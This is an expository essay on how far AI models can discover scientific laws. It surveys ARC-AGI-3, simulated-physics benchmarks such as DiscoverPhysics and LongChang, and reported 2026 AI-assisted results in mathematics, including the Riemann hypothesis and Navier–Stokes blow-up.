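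A high score could also come from training on similar games. ARC Prize can hide its games but not the kind of game it uses, so a developer could train a model on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize says it wants to discount such training when it reports scores, and it made the private games unlike the public ones partly for this reason. That difference makes memorised solutions an unlikely explanation, but general practice at exploring small grid worlds is much harder to rule out.

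### What the games ask of a player

The games involve all five steps. The player sees something unexpected, decides which parts of the screen matter, proposes a rule, tests it and uses it on later levels. Earlier failures show that these steps are separate. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, ARC Prize studied 160 runs in May by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1% at the time. Some runs noticed what an action did in one place but never turned this into a correct general rule. Others borrowed an inapplicable idea from a familiar game. A third group finished an early level without learning anything that worked on the next.

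But each step is easier than it was for the astronomers. A player knows from the start that there are rules to find, so any surprise is worth investigating. Bouvard had to consider whether the old sightings of Uranus were wrong, but a player of ARC-AGI-3 can trust what is on the screen. The player can also run an experiment in one move. Winning a level confirms that the player has understood enough of it, while Le Verrier had no similar way to find out that Vulcan was a mistake.

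The restriction to basic notions also limits how new a rule can be. At least two of ten untrained people had to work out each game, and they were prompted to stop after 20 minutes. A game whose rules required a concept as foreign to them as curved spacetime would have failed that test. The rules combine old concepts in new ways, which is comparable to Hall's modified law of gravity or, in simpler cases, to adding one more planet.

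Solving a game doesn't change the network either, so the next game begins with the same model, however many it has already solved. Rodionov's agents started each game with an empty workspace. Frieder's agents learned only through their current input and their files, without any training of the weights on the test games.

### The "invention gap"

In March, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models could automate a task only if they already had enough knowledge of the field and could get exact feedback on whether an answer was right. It thought machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. The later scores count against the need for prior knowledge of the field, at least for small worlds built from familiar notions. They are consistent with the need for exact feedback, because each game gives an unambiguous signal when the player wins.

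ARC Prize now makes a similar distinction between solving and inventing. In Faisal's account, the organisers see the year's mathematical proofs as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once people have stated them formally. They attribute these proofs to finding goals, planning, memory and exploration, the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. They use the term "invention gap" for what AI still lacks, the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

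ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of this ability, in the first quarter of 2027. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. Scoring it will be harder than counting moves. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew the rules of every game before anyone played it. If the designers of ARC-AGI-4 also know the idea that a player is supposed to invent, they will have to show that it is new to the machine.

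## Simulated worlds with altered physics

A player can win the ARC-AGI-3 games without measuring anything, but most laws of physics relate measured quantities. Researchers have therefore built simulated worlds in which objects obey different laws from those of the real world. A model can take measurements and run experiments in these worlds, but it can't recall their laws from a textbook.

The tests differ in how much the machine has to work out for itself. In the easiest, it is given the relevant quantities and has to find the formula that connects them. In harder ones, it is told only that there is a law to find. In the hardest, it is not told about laws at all, so it first has to notice that something is odd.

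### NewtonBench: altered formulas

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters known formulas from 12 areas of physics. Gravity, for example, might weaken with a power of distance other than 2, the kind of change Asaph Hall proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. The model being tested picks values for the variables, receives the result, and repeats this until it submits a formula. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which reuses the test, each area has three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three kinds of system, making 27 tasks per area and 324 in all. The simplest systems contain only the hidden law, and the others combine it with equations that the model already has.

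A formula counts as correct if it is mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, ignoring the values of constants. A language model judges this, and it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. GPT-5, the best of 11 models in October 2025, found 72.9% of the laws overall but only 29.9% in the hardest setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 65.0% overall and 13.9% in the hardest setting, where the other nine models each scored below 5%.

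Even small measurement errors lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy, by 13 to 15% at the lowest noise level that Zheng and colleagues tried. More noise lowered it further, but the model's formulas still predicted about equally well. The model was increasingly finding formulas that fitted the data but were not the law.

Giving the stronger models a tool for running code made them slightly worse. GPT-5-mini used the tool mostly to fit functions to data. Zheng and colleagues suspect that stronger models with the tool settle too early on a formula that fits well enough, but they call their evidence for this only suggestive.

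NewtonBench does not test the second of the five steps, deciding what matters, because the relevant variables for each task are already known, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out. BACON had the same advantage. A related test, *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), controls how much prior knowledge the model receives. Another, *Gravity-Bench-v1*, limits the number of observations a model can make of simulated orbits, some of which obey altered laws.

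### DiscoverPhysics: finding the law of motion

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) introduced 22 worlds that depart further from ordinary physics. Some contain invisible particles, an extra dimension of space or a force that changes with time. The prompt states that there is a law to discover and that it may differ from the laws of our universe, but not how.

A round of experiments works as follows:

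1. The model lists the test particles it wants to release. It usually chooses their starting positions and velocities, and in some worlds also their charges, meaning properties that determine how strongly they produce or respond to a force. It also chooses when to measure them.
2. The simulator moves the particles according to the hidden law and returns their positions and velocities, with random errors added to the positions.
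3. The model can propose a formula and have a program find the constants that best fit the data collected so far.

After at most 16 rounds, the model submits a short explanation and a program that implements its law. It has to pass on two scores:

- **Prediction:** the program predicts the paths of particles that the model has not seen. The mean squared error has to be below 10% of the variance of those paths.
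- **Explanation:** another model, Claude Opus 4.6, marks the explanation from 0 to 10 using a rubric written by people. The explanation needs at least 9.

Wiemann and colleagues ran 11 models five times in each world. These are the results for four of them, with explanation scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Average explanation score | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
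|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but after five attempts it had passed 8 worlds and Claude Opus 4.7 had passed 11. That difference is too small to rank the two models with confidence. They also ran at different default effort settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.7. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is much clearer. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

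### A force that changes direction

One of the worlds contains a fixed particle and a moving one. The model can set two numbers, p₁ and p₂, without knowing what they mean. At distance r and time t, the moving particle accelerates towards the fixed one by

a = 0.8 × (p₁/p₂) × cos(πt/2) / r

p₁ is the strength of the source, and p₂ acts as the moving particle's mass. The cosine starts at 1, falls to 0 at t = 1 and −1 at t = 2, and returns to 1 at t = 4, so the force alternates between attraction and repulsion.

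Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 that differed only in their random seed. In the first run, the model saw that the particle's velocity oscillated, so it took measurements over a much longer period. It concluded that the force itself depended on time, fitted the constants and submitted the right law after four rounds.

In the second run, the model looked at the early motion and guessed a steady force proportional to 1/r. It then measured over even shorter times, where its guess was nearly true. At t = 0.1, the force has weakened by only about 1%. The program for fitting constants returned an error, so the guess was never tested that way. After five of its 16 rounds, the model submitted the steady force, confident that it was right.

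The successful run shows that Opus 4.7 could find this law. The other run failed at the fourth step, which is testing a hypothesis against alternatives, because the model chose experiments in which a steady force and a changing one look the same.

Choosing experiments well helped overall. When Wiemann and colleagues had the computer pick the starting positions at random instead, both leading models did worse. The open models performed about the same either way, which suggests that they were not choosing their experiments very well.

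### Invisible particles

The two leading models failed most consistently in worlds where they had to infer something hidden. In one world, 20 visible and 10 invisible particles attract the test particles. Neither model ever proposed invisible particles. GPT-5.5 instead explained the motion by adding a general pull towards the centre, or by giving the visible particles prescribed orbits. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could account for, and attributed it to noise and chaotic close encounters.

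Le Verrier faced a similar problem with Uranus and explained a far smaller discrepancy in its orbit by proposing an unseen planet. The models had certainly read about both Neptune and dark matter, so they knew the concept of unseen mass but failed to see that it applied. Le Verrier did have the advantage of good reason to trust his law of gravity, while the models had been told that theirs might be wrong.

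Another world has 30 fixed particles of three kinds, which look identical but have strengths of 1, 3 and −2. In all ten runs, the two models ended up assigning every particle the same strength. In two of those runs, Opus 4.7 had worked out from the data that the strengths differed, but discarded the result as overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern).

Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 sort its own and GPT-5.5's failures in the 11 public worlds by main cause, so the categories are only a rough guide. Of GPT-5.5's 20 failures to predict accurately, nine came from never considering the right kind of law and eight from numerical errors when particles passed close to each other. Opus 4.7 had 30 such failures, with more varied causes. The most common, with eight cases, was a lack of experiments that could separate rival hypotheses.

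### Prediction and explanation

The network trained to predict orbits showed that a model can predict accurately without finding the most general law. DiscoverPhysics shows something similar in large models, which can also put their hypotheses into words. GPT-5.5 explained the worlds better than Opus 4.7 with only two, four or eight rounds, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth round while its predictions kept getting more accurate. Opus 4.7 kept improving on both and gave better explanations than GPT-5.5 at 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5.5 choosing a law early and then adjusting the constants instead of reconsidering the law.

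Other models also adjusted familiar formulas instead of introducing new quantities. In a world where the force fades almost to nothing beyond a certain distance, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a force proportional to 1/r^1.5. Like Hall's exponent, this leaves out a quantity the law needs, which here is the distance at which the force starts to fade.

The two scores can also disagree for reasons unrelated to understanding. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the right formula in four of five runs but failed on prediction. One of the unseen particles passed through the source, where the distance is zero and the formula gives an infinite force. GPT-5.5's programs handled this differently from the simulator.

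An example in the other direction comes from a world built on the fractional Laplacian, an operator that generalises the one describing Newtonian gravity. Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force with a strength of 0.16. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.0005, but the judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it missed the operator. In two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian with exponent ½ produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength of 1/(2π), or about 0.16. If the designers used that exponent, the judge marked down a correct law because it was not stated in their terms.

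The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, also belongs to the same family as the top-scoring model. Wiemann and colleagues reply that a biased judge would be unlikely to rate GPT-5.5's explanations higher at three of the four round limits. This makes strong favouritism unlikely, but a slight bias could still affect which explanations pass, because the pass mark is 9 out of 10. They report no human scores, so it is unclear whether passing half the worlds is good or bad by a physicist's standards.

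### LongChang: nothing to look for

Models in DiscoverPhysics are told that they are looking for a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents LongChang, a test without this help. It puts a model in a simulated glass room with balls, boxes and, in some scenes, coloured floor tiles. The prompt begins "Explore freely and report what you learn" and then lists what the model can do: push, throw, hold and move objects, wait, and build tools such as pendulums and scales.

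Of the 15 scenes, one has ordinary physics and each of the others has one altered law. For example, in one scene heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another balls swap colours when they touch. The model keeps notes over up to 100 turns, then writes a report. The report may include only interpretations already in the notes, so the model cannot invent an explanation at the end.

A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checks whether the report states the altered law correctly, including which objects it affects and under what conditions, and whether the experiments support every claim. A run counts as a discovery only if it passes both checks.

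GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs in the altered scenes (16.7%), with three runs per scene. The other 11 models made none.

### A ball that starts moving by itself

In Scene 15, a constant force pushes the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. A model that pushes something every few seconds will therefore keep the force off and see nothing unusual.

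When the red ball stopped after a push, Astra at first took this as evidence that no lasting force acted on it. Later, the red ball started to move while Astra was holding the blue ball for a collision test. Astra postponed the test and measured how long the red ball took to restart. It then pushed the blue ball to see whether that would also delay the red ball's restart, and so discovered the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

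The two models had the same starting scene and prompt, and both observed the anomaly. Only Astra treated it as something to explain, which is the difference the test is meant to detect. But this compares only two selected runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash is a smaller, faster model that used an average of 11 of its 100 turns, so it rarely had time to follow anything up.

Astra also devised a good test to distinguish between two explanations in the colour-swapping scene. When a red ball and a blue ball collided, they changed colours, and a second collision changed them back. Either the balls were exchanging colours or each was switching between red and blue on its own. Astra collided two red balls, which would both stay red if they exchanged colours but both turn blue if they switched independently. They stayed red, which ruled out independent switching.

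### Hints, turns and tools

Yang and colleagues changed the conditions for Astra one at a time:

| Condition | Runs with a discovery |
|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns | 16.7% (7 of 42) |
| With a stated task and a hint | 28.6% (12 of 42) |
| Up to 500 turns | 14.3% (6 of 42) |
| Without building tools | 4.8% (2 of 42) |

In the hint condition, Astra was told that the room might have unusual laws, asked to find them and given a clue about the scene. It still failed in more than 70% of runs, so noticing that there was something to investigate was only part of the difficulty. Astra more often failed to work out the complete law. For example, in one report on the scene where red balls attract each other, Astra established the attraction but not how it changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

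The extra turns made no difference because Astra stopped after about 40 turns under either limit, sometimes with questions unanswered. Astra had worked out nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game, but those games show a player when it has won. Nothing in the glass room indicates that an explanation is incomplete, so the model has to judge this for itself, as a scientist does.

The results for tools are harder to interpret. Astra built a working tool in only 11 of 45 runs, while Claude Opus 5 built one in 44 of 45 but made no discovery. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference between two discoveries and seven, or between seven and 12.

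The room with ordinary physics tests for false alarms. The judge rejected 13 of 36 reports from it because they claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation of something ordinary. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. The judge rejected none of Astra's three reports.

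### How strict the judge was

The score of 16.7% for Astra and zero for everyone else depends heavily on the evidence check:

| Model | Correct law | All claims supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 identified the law in seven runs, one fewer than Astra, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. A single unsupported claim is enough to fail a report, and Opus 5 probably had more chances to make one because it explored for 86 turns on average, compared with 39 for Astra. Requiring evidence is reasonable because it excludes lucky guesses, but a score of zero doesn't distinguish a model that found the law and overstated something else from one that noticed nothing.

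The judge is an OpenAI model, and the two OpenAI models in the test have by far the highest scores for evidence. They may simply be more careful, but Yang and colleagues used no human markers to confirm this. Astra also reviewed every tool that the models tried to build, including its own. A second judge from another company could easily check the result.

Yang and colleagues did not test people either. The volunteers who played altered versions of Angry Birds noticed 96% of the changes, so people might well notice more than the models did. But people might still fail to state a complete law with its conditions and timing, which the judge also requires.

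### Evidence that agents ignore

The failures in DiscoverPhysics and LongChang often began when the model made an observation and then did not use it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, measured how common this is. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields, such as identifying metals in a solution by adding chemicals or working out a hidden electrical circuit from measurements. For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the agent's written record as hypotheses, tests, evidence or changes of belief.

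In 68% of these records, the agent ignored a result it had obtained. It stated a hypothesis but never tested it in 53%, and revised a belief because evidence had contradicted it in only 26%. These overall figures include routine tasks, in which an agent may have little reason to revise anything. On tasks that required a hypothesis, agents still ignored evidence in 60% of the records.

On 25 of the records, the labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time. But a written record can omit part of what a model computed, so some of the evidence may have affected the agent without the agent mentioning it. The three models in the study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all much less capable than the systems of late 2026.

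*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) describes a method that does not depend on written records. It removes the evidence for the official answer from the data, or makes the evidence point to a different answer, and checks whether the agent changes its answer. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the order of the data, had no more effect than running the agent again. When the evidence was removed, Claude agents often noticed the problem but kept their answer, and the original benchmark would still have given them 77% of its credit. Some of that credit must have come from something other than the data, perhaps the models' prior knowledge.

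### Making agents compare hypotheses

A harness might require models to revise their beliefs if they don't do so by themselves. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that an agent with an ordinary planning method went from hypotheses to tests but never stated a belief and then updated it. The agent did so when it used a protocol that links each belief to specific evidence.

In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) made the agent keep several rival hypotheses, six in the main version. Each hypothesis is a causal model, with a diagram of which quantities affect which and an equation for each effect. The agent looks for an experiment for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most, and records those predictions before running it. Afterwards it describes in words what each hypothesis got wrong, revises the hypotheses, and discards any revision that conflicts with earlier results.

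With GPT-5.5, this raised the share of DiscoverPhysics worlds passed in one attempt from 7.3% to 56.4%. With GPT-5.4 it rose from 1.9% to 38.1%. Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered to GPT-5.5:

| Version | Average explanation score |
|---|---|
| Complete, with six hypotheses | 75.1% |
| One hypothesis | 63.3% |
| Hypotheses as ordinary text | 48.2% |
| Random experiments | 47.5% |

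The starting score of 7.3% is much lower than the 21.7% that Wiemann and colleagues reported for the same model. Zhao and colleagues write that they used all 22 worlds, but their percentages look more like results from 11 worlds, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. The improvement within Zhao and colleagues' experiment is still large.

The results for EvoSCM also suggest that the right kind of harness can make a large difference. This counts against a conclusion of Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the choice of harness explained only 1.5% of the variation in success and argued that better harnesses alone could not fix the agents' reasoning. They had compared two general-purpose harnesses, neither of which made the agent keep track of rival hypotheses. As with Schema in the ARC-AGI-3 games, though, people supplied EvoSCM's method, so they deserve part of the credit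 for the fourth step.

Zhao and colleagues trace one run in the world where the force fades beyond a certain distance. By round 9 the agent's law had a force proportional to 1/r, which was too strong at middle distances. By round 30 the agent had added a factor that made the force fade and a new constant, which DeepSeek-R1 had missed, for the distance at which this happens.

By round 59 the agent had replaced r with √(r² + ε²), which keeps the force finite when r is zero. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a model from nuclear physics. But Wiemann and colleagues had built a small term of this kind into their simulator to prevent numerical errors, so the agent had probably discovered a feature of the software. Inferring it was an achievement, since nobody had told the agent about it, but it also shows that a simulated world can contain laws its designers did not intend as part of the physics.

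The finished hypotheses also helped other models. Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, passed no worlds by itself but passed 39.9% in one attempt when given hypotheses that GPT-5.6 Sol had developed. The small model could apply laws it had not discovered, as people do with most of the science they know.

### When a model can only observe

EvoSCM did far worse with random experiments, so much of its success came from choosing its own. Astronomers could not experiment on Uranus or Mercury. *MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026) tests models under the same restriction. The model cannot alter the system, but it decides what to measure, when, and how precisely. It has a fixed measurement budget, and more precise measurements use more of it. It must then predict what the system will do later.

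The test includes moving objects, fluids and quantum particles, with both normal and altered laws. Jain and colleagues tried four Gemini models, all older than Gemini 4. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was inaccurate even under normal physics. Its predicted positions for moving objects were off by 29% of the diagonal of the space they moved in. Altered laws generally made the models' predictions worse.

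Instructions to plan measurements systematically often helped. With gravity proportional to 1/r, they cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's error from 11.4 to 1.2 times the diagonal of the space, but the predicted positions were still outside the space.

In a simpler version, Jain and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the form of the altered law and asked it to estimate only one constant. The law made objects harder to accelerate in directions they had recently accelerated in, and the constant set the strength of this effect. The model's estimates were accurate when the constant was zero, as in ordinary physics, but consistently too low otherwise. Its prior knowledge of ordinary physics had apparently biased its estimates.

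When asked for the law, the models found the correct formula only for gravity proportional to 1/r. Physics textbooks discuss this as the standard form of gravity in a two-dimensional world, so the models may have succeeded partly by recognising it.

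## What AI systems discovered in mathematics and science in 2026

The designers of a simulated world know its laws, so they can check whether a model has found them. In 2026 AI systems also answered questions that nobody had answered before. Each of these discoveries is a single case, so it shows that such a result is possible but not how often the same attempt fails. A report of a discovery is most useful when it makes clear who chose the question, who supplied the main idea and whether the answer needed a new concept.

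### Old questions

In mathematics, people had chosen all the best-known questions long before:

| Question | Who posed it | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A conjecture that had stood for 80 years | Paul Erdős | False (May) |
| The Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | False (July) |
| Can a smooth outside force drive a fluid to infinite speed? | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | Yes (September) |
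| The Exponential Time Hypothesis | Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, 1999 | False (October) |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | True (November) |
| Can a fluid reach infinite speed without an outside force? | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | Yes (November) |

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials. One such map sends each pair of numbers (x, y) to (x + y², y). It preserves area, and another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map scales areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample was a new object of a familiar kind, as Neptune was, but unlike Neptune it broke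 the rule that people had been relying on.

Three of the six answers were disproofs, which is some evidence against Thomas Wolf's worry that models are too obedient to doubt what they have learned. A model that could only repeat prevailing opinion probably wouldn't have found them. But mathematicians had already labelled these statements conjectures, which are easier to doubt than statements nobody thinks to question.

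### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clearest case of a machine supplying the main idea comes from computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which each condition lists three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one of them must hold. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is satisfied. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

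Better methods than trying them all had existed for years. Kovacs-Deak (2021), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, lists one that takes about 1.3303ⁿ steps and another that uses random numbers and takes about 1.308ⁿ, or roughly 500 billion steps for 100 variables. Each advance had lowered the number raised to the power n, but the growth was still exponential. From this experience, Impagliazzo and Paturi hypothesized that s, the smallest number for which methods taking about 2 to the power sn steps exist, is greater than zero. Because of the random method, s was already known to be at most 0.39.

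In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that s, the greatest lower bound on the exponential rates at which 3-SAT can be solved, is above zero. The AI proved that s is zero. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. People had still chosen the question, and the hypothesis specified what would refute it, a method that beats every exponential rate.

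Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis and have now lost their support. In this respect, the refutation resembles a change to an established law more than the discovery of a planet. But an algorithm is still a new arrangement of known operations, and computer scientists understood this one well enough to simplify it. Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that simpler proofs appeared within days.

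### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so a blow-up would show where the equations stop describing real fluids.

Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out on 3 September that the answer would hardly change weather forecasts or climate models, because engineers already know what their simulations can do. The problem was valuable for the ideas people might develop while solving it. Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated solution would settle the question and spoil it as a source of further advances.

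Five days later, OpenAI published a proof of blow-up under a smooth outside force. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. At almost the same time, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released similar results for related equations, including the Euler equations, which leave out friction. They also relied heavily on AI.

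Tao (2026) explains how the construction of Alpöge and Buckmaster works. The construction starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple has almost no effect on the larger flow. Just before the blow-up, the ripple becomes dominant, and the next, even finer ripple grows on top of it. The outside force makes up for whatever the construction leaves unbalanced.

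Tao notes in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach in earlier work. For similar equations, they had needed a force that was not perfectly smooth, a limitation that Alpöge and Buckmaster removed. The main idea of Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof therefore came from people, and AI helped to extend it.

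The source of the idea behind OpenAI's proof is disputed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first prompted its model after word of his unpublished work with Alpöge had reached the company. He doubts that a model given only the problem statement would find the outside-force route within a few days, but says he does not know how OpenAI's model found its proof and is not accusing anyone. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

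Besides reputations, the dispute affects whether people or the agents get credit for the second of the five steps, deciding what matters. There were many ways to approach the problem, and most would have led nowhere. If OpenAI's staff directed the agents to the outside-force version because they had heard that it was working for someone else, then people did that step. If the agents chose that version themselves, they did a step that people had performed for nearly every discovery program since BACON. The finished proof can't show who made the choice, because it would look the same in both cases.

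On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that blow-up can happen with no outside force. They used a computer to find a flow that nearly repeats itself on ever smaller scales, then proved that an exactly repeating flow exists close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this strategy as one of the expected paths.

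Such a flow blows up because its speed doubles infinitely many times in a finite time. Under the Navier–Stokes equations, a half-size copy of a flow goes through the same motions in a quarter of the time and at twice the speed. Suppose the first cycle lasts one second and ends in a half-size copy of the starting flow. The next cycle takes a quarter of a second, the one after that a sixteenth, and so on. Together the cycles take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and the speed doubles with each one. Mathematicians already had this idea but lacked a flow that worked and a proof precise enough to confirm it.

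### The key idea of the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers are spread. If each prime p and each of its powers (p², p³ and so on) counts as log p instead of 1, the total up to any number x is close to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the difference between the total and x never grows much faster than √x, which is a million when x is a trillion.

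Riemann traced the error to the zeros of the zeta function. Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error, and if the zero's real part is β, the wave's height grows in proportion to x^β. The Riemann hypothesis is that β is ½ for all of these zeros. When x is a trillion, x^β is one million if β is ½ and about 16 million if β is 0.6, and the gap widens as x grows.

Mathematicians had long since proved a similar statement about equations in finite number systems. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a fairly simple way of doing this, which depends on counting solutions:

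1. Construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution of the equation.
2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so there are at most D solutions.
3. Arrange for it to be zero several times over at each solution, as (t − 3)² is zero twice over at t = 3.
4. If it is zero m times over at every solution, there are at most D/m solutions.

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, for example, there can be at most 100 solutions. The number m is called the multiplicity, and mathematicians find it by taking derivatives, because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. The method fails at this step for ordinary primes because a whole number such as 12 has no derivative.

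*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got past this obstacle. Alpöge was combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to a comparable situation in the real one. There they could use theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift in a chain would imitate one unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of √x lifts, which is a million lifts when x is a trillion. Alpöge expected that detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

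The rest of the argument turns this imitation of multiplicity into a statement about zeros. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides it into three parts:

- **A ceiling.** The chains of lifts, together with other methods from number theory, keep certain weighted sums over primes below x to the power ½ + 9ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. The ceiling holds throughout certain ranges, each running from some number Y to Y to the power 3/2, and such ranges occur however far out one looks.
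- **No zeros to the right.** A zero with β above ½ would produce a wave that eventually broke through the ceiling. An upper limit is enough because a wave goes up as well as down.
- **No zeros to the left.** Zeros come in mirror pairs around ½, so a zero with β = 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6, which the previous part has ruled out.

Almost all the difficulty is in the ceiling. The other two parts use well-understood methods.

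A person chose the direction and the analogy with Stepanov, while Claude supplied at least one surprising idea and much of the technical work. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Farmer's test for abduction was whether a system could propose that two separately developed structures correspond. The match between lifts and multiplicity comes close to passing that test, but Alpöge had already led Claude to where the match could be found.

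The work took six weeks. Mowshowitz dates it from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November. The work also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe how primes are distributed among, for example, the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 statements and definitions on which the result depends. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checks.

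### Whether the proof contains a new concept

On the day of the announcement, Tao's first impression was that the proof used the full strength of existing methods in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a body of work that connects number theory with symmetrical functions. Zador likewise writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in it.

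In March, by Zador's account, Tao had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October he still thought it was out of reach for AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. He was wrong about the date, but a new connection between areas may describe what happened quite well.

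Zador tried to measure how many areas the proof connects. He took five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI and three by people, and sorted their steps into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five. In 29% of the cases where one step relied on another, the two steps belonged to different fields, which was also the highest share. Zador, who is not a mathematician, acknowledges that these figures are rough. The sorting was automatic and relied on the names of files and results.

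He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves. The comparison understates what Claude did. Even if each of the 76,000 lines in the short version offered only two options, there would be 2 to the power 76,000 possible proofs, a number with almost 23,000 digits. No computer could search more than a negligible fraction of them, so Claude must have had a very useful inductive bias, much of which probably came from reading the literature of every field.

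Of the three degrees of novelty, the proof seems closest to the middle one, a new combination of existing concepts. This judgment is provisional because nobody yet understands the whole argument. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

Attempts to explain the proof have left its hardest part unexplained. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a 265-page guide that derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. The Lean proof establishes that inequality, but the guide only reduces it to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves out the crucial estimate. The difficulty of the whole proof rests on this estimate, so a new concept would most likely be found there.

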